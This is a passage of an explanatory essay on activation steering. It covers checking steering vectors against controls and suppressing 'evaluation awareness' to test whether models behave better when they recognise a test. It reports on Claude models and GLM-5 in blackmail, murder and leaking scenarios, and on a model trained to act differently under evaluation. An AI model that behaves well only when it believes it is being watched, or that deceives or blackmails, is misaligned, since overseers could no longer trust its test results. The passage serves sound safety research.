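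*Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes another way to connect steering with normal behaviour. Steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. In unsteered transcripts, activations for positive emotion were also unusually high just before destructive actions. The two results together are better evidence of a natural mechanism than the steering result alone, although the unsteered result is only a correlation.

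Researchers also need to show that the labelled vector, rather than any similar disturbance, caused the effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a labelled vector with controls built by the same procedure but with randomised signs.

### Steering in safety evaluations

The third claim matters most when a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. To check for this, researchers find a direction that represents being tested and suppress it during a safety test. If the model then misbehaves more, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But suppressing the direction might also have encouraged misbehaviour directly or weakened the model's safety training in general.

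*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* recounts that Anthropic's early results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by steering vector. One vector stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing how often it misbehaved, while another raised the share of misaligned answers to 8%. A model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it, so the first result doesn't show that awareness had no influence on its behaviour.

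Anthropic continued to use the method in 2026. The post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports "modest increases" in misaligned behaviour when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. The post adds that the model might notice the steering and react to it, which is another possible confound. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar test. When Anthropic repeated it on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

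Unrelated vectors can also change the results of a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute's transparency team reproduced Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, states that a vector for placing a book on the top rather than the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The team tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't broken the model. Such tests can rule out a general collapse, but they can't show that evaluation awareness caused the change in blackmail.

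*steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compares a vector for automated grading with a random vector of the same length. Raising the steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the rate in a "murder" scenario from 0.54 to 0.88 with the grading vector, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 with the random vector. In a scenario about leaking information, the same change raised the rate by 0.16 with the grading vector and lowered it by 0.16 with the random one. The control therefore supports an effect specific to the grading vector much better in the first scenario than in the second.

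The most direct test uses a model whose unsteered behaviour is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints, which label the kinds of data a program uses, during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector could then make the model act during an evaluation as it did in deployment. This shows that the method can work, but a model trained to have one artificial habit may be easier to steer correctly than one that has learned to recognise tests on its own.

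The effect may also vary between models and over time. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing test awareness affected safety differently across models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns that future models may recover from steering during a test, as Llama-3.3-70B already sometimes does. A fluent transcript could therefore come from a model that had largely overcome the intervention.

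### One case with four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer adds a vector to reduce needless refusals and wants to combine a fluency score with a measure of distance. Morise's framework offers one such measure. It compares how often each feature of a sparse autoencoder is active in two sets of activations. If a feature is active with probability p in one set and q in the other, its contribution is

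H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The contribution is zero if the feature is equally common in both sets, about 0.12 bits for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and 1 bit if the feature is always active in one set and never in the other. The sum over features can miss unnatural combinations, because it counts each feature separately.

The developer should measure how far the activations are from natural ones while the steered model reads fixed text, as Morise does in one experiment, so that garbled output can't affect the result. In the table, "near" means no further from natural activations than a second natural sample would be.

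| Text | Activations | What to conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Near | The vector works on these requests, with no sign of damage | Jailbreaks and long conversations |
| Fluent | Far | The vector works on these requests, possibly through a hidden pathway | Jailbreaks and more varied contexts, then whether the effect survives when activations move back towards the natural range |
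| Broken | Near | The measured distance doesn't explain the damage | Which words the vector promotes, a second measure of distance, and steering fewer tokens |
| Broken | Far | Unnatural activations may be the cause, but so may other effects of strong steering | Whether moving activations back restores fluency better than an equally large change in another direction |

Goyal and Daumé's difference-in-means vector for Llama belongs in one of the fluent rows. We can't tell which because they didn't measure distance, but it failed under jailbreaks, which is reason enough not to use it as it is. The trained vector that broke Qwen belongs in one of the broken rows. Goyal and Daumé chose its strength by how well the model distinguished harmless from harmful requests, with no limit on perplexity, so the developer should try a lower strength first. Once the text is fluent, the developer should repeat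 the jailbreak test, since the small loss of safety may have depended on broken answers.
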